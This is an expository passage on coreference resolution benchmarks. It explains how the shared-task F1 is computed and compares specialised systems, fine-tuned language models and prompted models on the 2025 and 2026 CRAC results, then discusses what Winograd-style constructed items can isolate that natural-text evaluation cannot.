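The official score averages three kinds of F1, including the one in the LingMess table. For that F1, each expression's recall is the share of its true group that the system put with it, and its precision is the share of the system's group that truly belongs with it. Suppose a text refers to Anna three times and to Maria twice, and a system puts one "her" that means Anna in Maria's group. Averaged over the five expressions, precision and recall are both 0.73, so one wrong pronoun lowers this F1 from 100 to 73. These scores are therefore not comparable with accuracy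 on two-choice items.

*Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík et al., 2025) reports results for 22 datasets, and *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík et al., 2026) for 27.

| Kind of system | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best specialised system (CorPipe) | 75.84 | 77.11 |
| Best language model trained for the task | 62.96 (Gemma 3 12B) | 74.32 (Gemma 3 27B) |
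| Best language model that only received a prompt | 61.74 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.19 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Baseline, a small specialised system | 56.01 | 54.54 |

The reversal probably persisted until at least 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.6% on WinoGrande in the study by Ojastu and colleagues, yet it finished 14 points behind CorPipe on natural text. CorPipe has no Winograd score to compare, but it would probably not approach 89.6%, since Maverick, a system of the same general kind, scored only 0.60 on WinoGrande's items about people. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before, don't show whether the reversal holds for the strongest models of late 2026.

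Much of the gap comes from finding the expressions to group, rather than from working out which ones refer to the same thing. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked only 54% of the expressions that the annotators had marked, compared with 87% for CorPipe, and a system cannot put an expression in the right group if it never marks it. Its prompt contained at most three examples per dataset, each of up to 500 words, which gave it little evidence about whether an expression such as "trees" should be marked. Porada and Cheung saw a similar effect in 2024 with a prompt that did not mark the candidates, so that the model had to write out the noun itself. This prompt worked well on some Winograd sets but gave results near chance on four sets of natural text.

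The notation used to mark the groups also affects scores. In *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026) describe how they developed that year's best language-model entry. They first trained a small version of Gemma on the same texts marked in different ways. Long tags around each expression gave a score of 45.33. Short tags, simpler numbering and a single tag after the main word of each expression raised it to 54.40. For the final system, they trained the large version on all the datasets together, then separately on each one because the guidelines differ.

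With this training, the language model scored almost as well as CorPipe in English, the language of Porada and Cheung's tests. It averaged 80.4 on the three English datasets of 2026, and CorPipe averaged 81.3. But a language model trained on annotated documents is itself a specialised system, and CorPipe is also built on a language model. The remaining contrast is between systems trained on annotators' decisions and systems given only a prompt.

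A good average on natural text does not guarantee good results on all of it. The two best language-model entries of 2026, which both relied mainly on Gemma 3 27B, scored 74.32 and 73.83 overall, but 80.2 and 60.5 on a set of long extracts from French novels.

### What constructed items can isolate

Novák and colleagues call Winograd-style tests an "overly narrow view" of coreference resolution. That narrowness is also the best argument for the tests, because several clues in natural text usually point to the same answer, and a correct answer rarely shows which one the system used. Maverick was right on 94% of the PreCo items but 60% of the WinoGrande items about people, where guessing would give 50%. The PreCo score alone would not have shown how poorly it did when only the meaning of the sentence determines the answer.

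A hypothetical example shows how the ranking of two systems can reverse between tests. Suppose grammar, word order and prominence settle 90% of the pronouns in a test drawn from ordinary text, and the other 10% depend on meaning. One system gets all the rule-governed pronouns right and guesses on the rest, getting half of them right, so it scores 95%. Another gets every meaning-dependent pronoun right but misses 7% of the rule-governed ones, so it scores 93.7%. On a test in which every item depends on meaning, the first system scores 50% and the second 100%.

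Porada defends simple, controlled items on similar grounds. They avoid the dispute over definitions. For example, nobody doubts that "he" in the WinoGrande sentence about Robert and Samuel refers to Robert, who woke up later. Researchers can also change one thing at a time. If they replace "Robert" with "my friend", the answer should stay the same, and a system that changes its answer has a problem that would not show up in an average over natural documents. In experiments first published in 2021, Porada tested whether models could judge which events are plausible, the judgement that underlies these items. Models of that time could rate "a person breathing" as highly plausible but not "a dentist breathing".

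The isolation is imperfect because a system may solve a Winograd schema by substitution and still mishandle the grammar of an ordinary pronoun. Porada therefore recommends using both kinds of test and not treating either as a harder version of the other.

Researchers could also look for the harder cases within natural text. They could use the rule-based dcoref as a weak solver and score other systems separately on the pronouns it gets wrong, which would show how those systems do when dcoref's rules fail. People would have to check those items first, as with any items selected by a system's errors.
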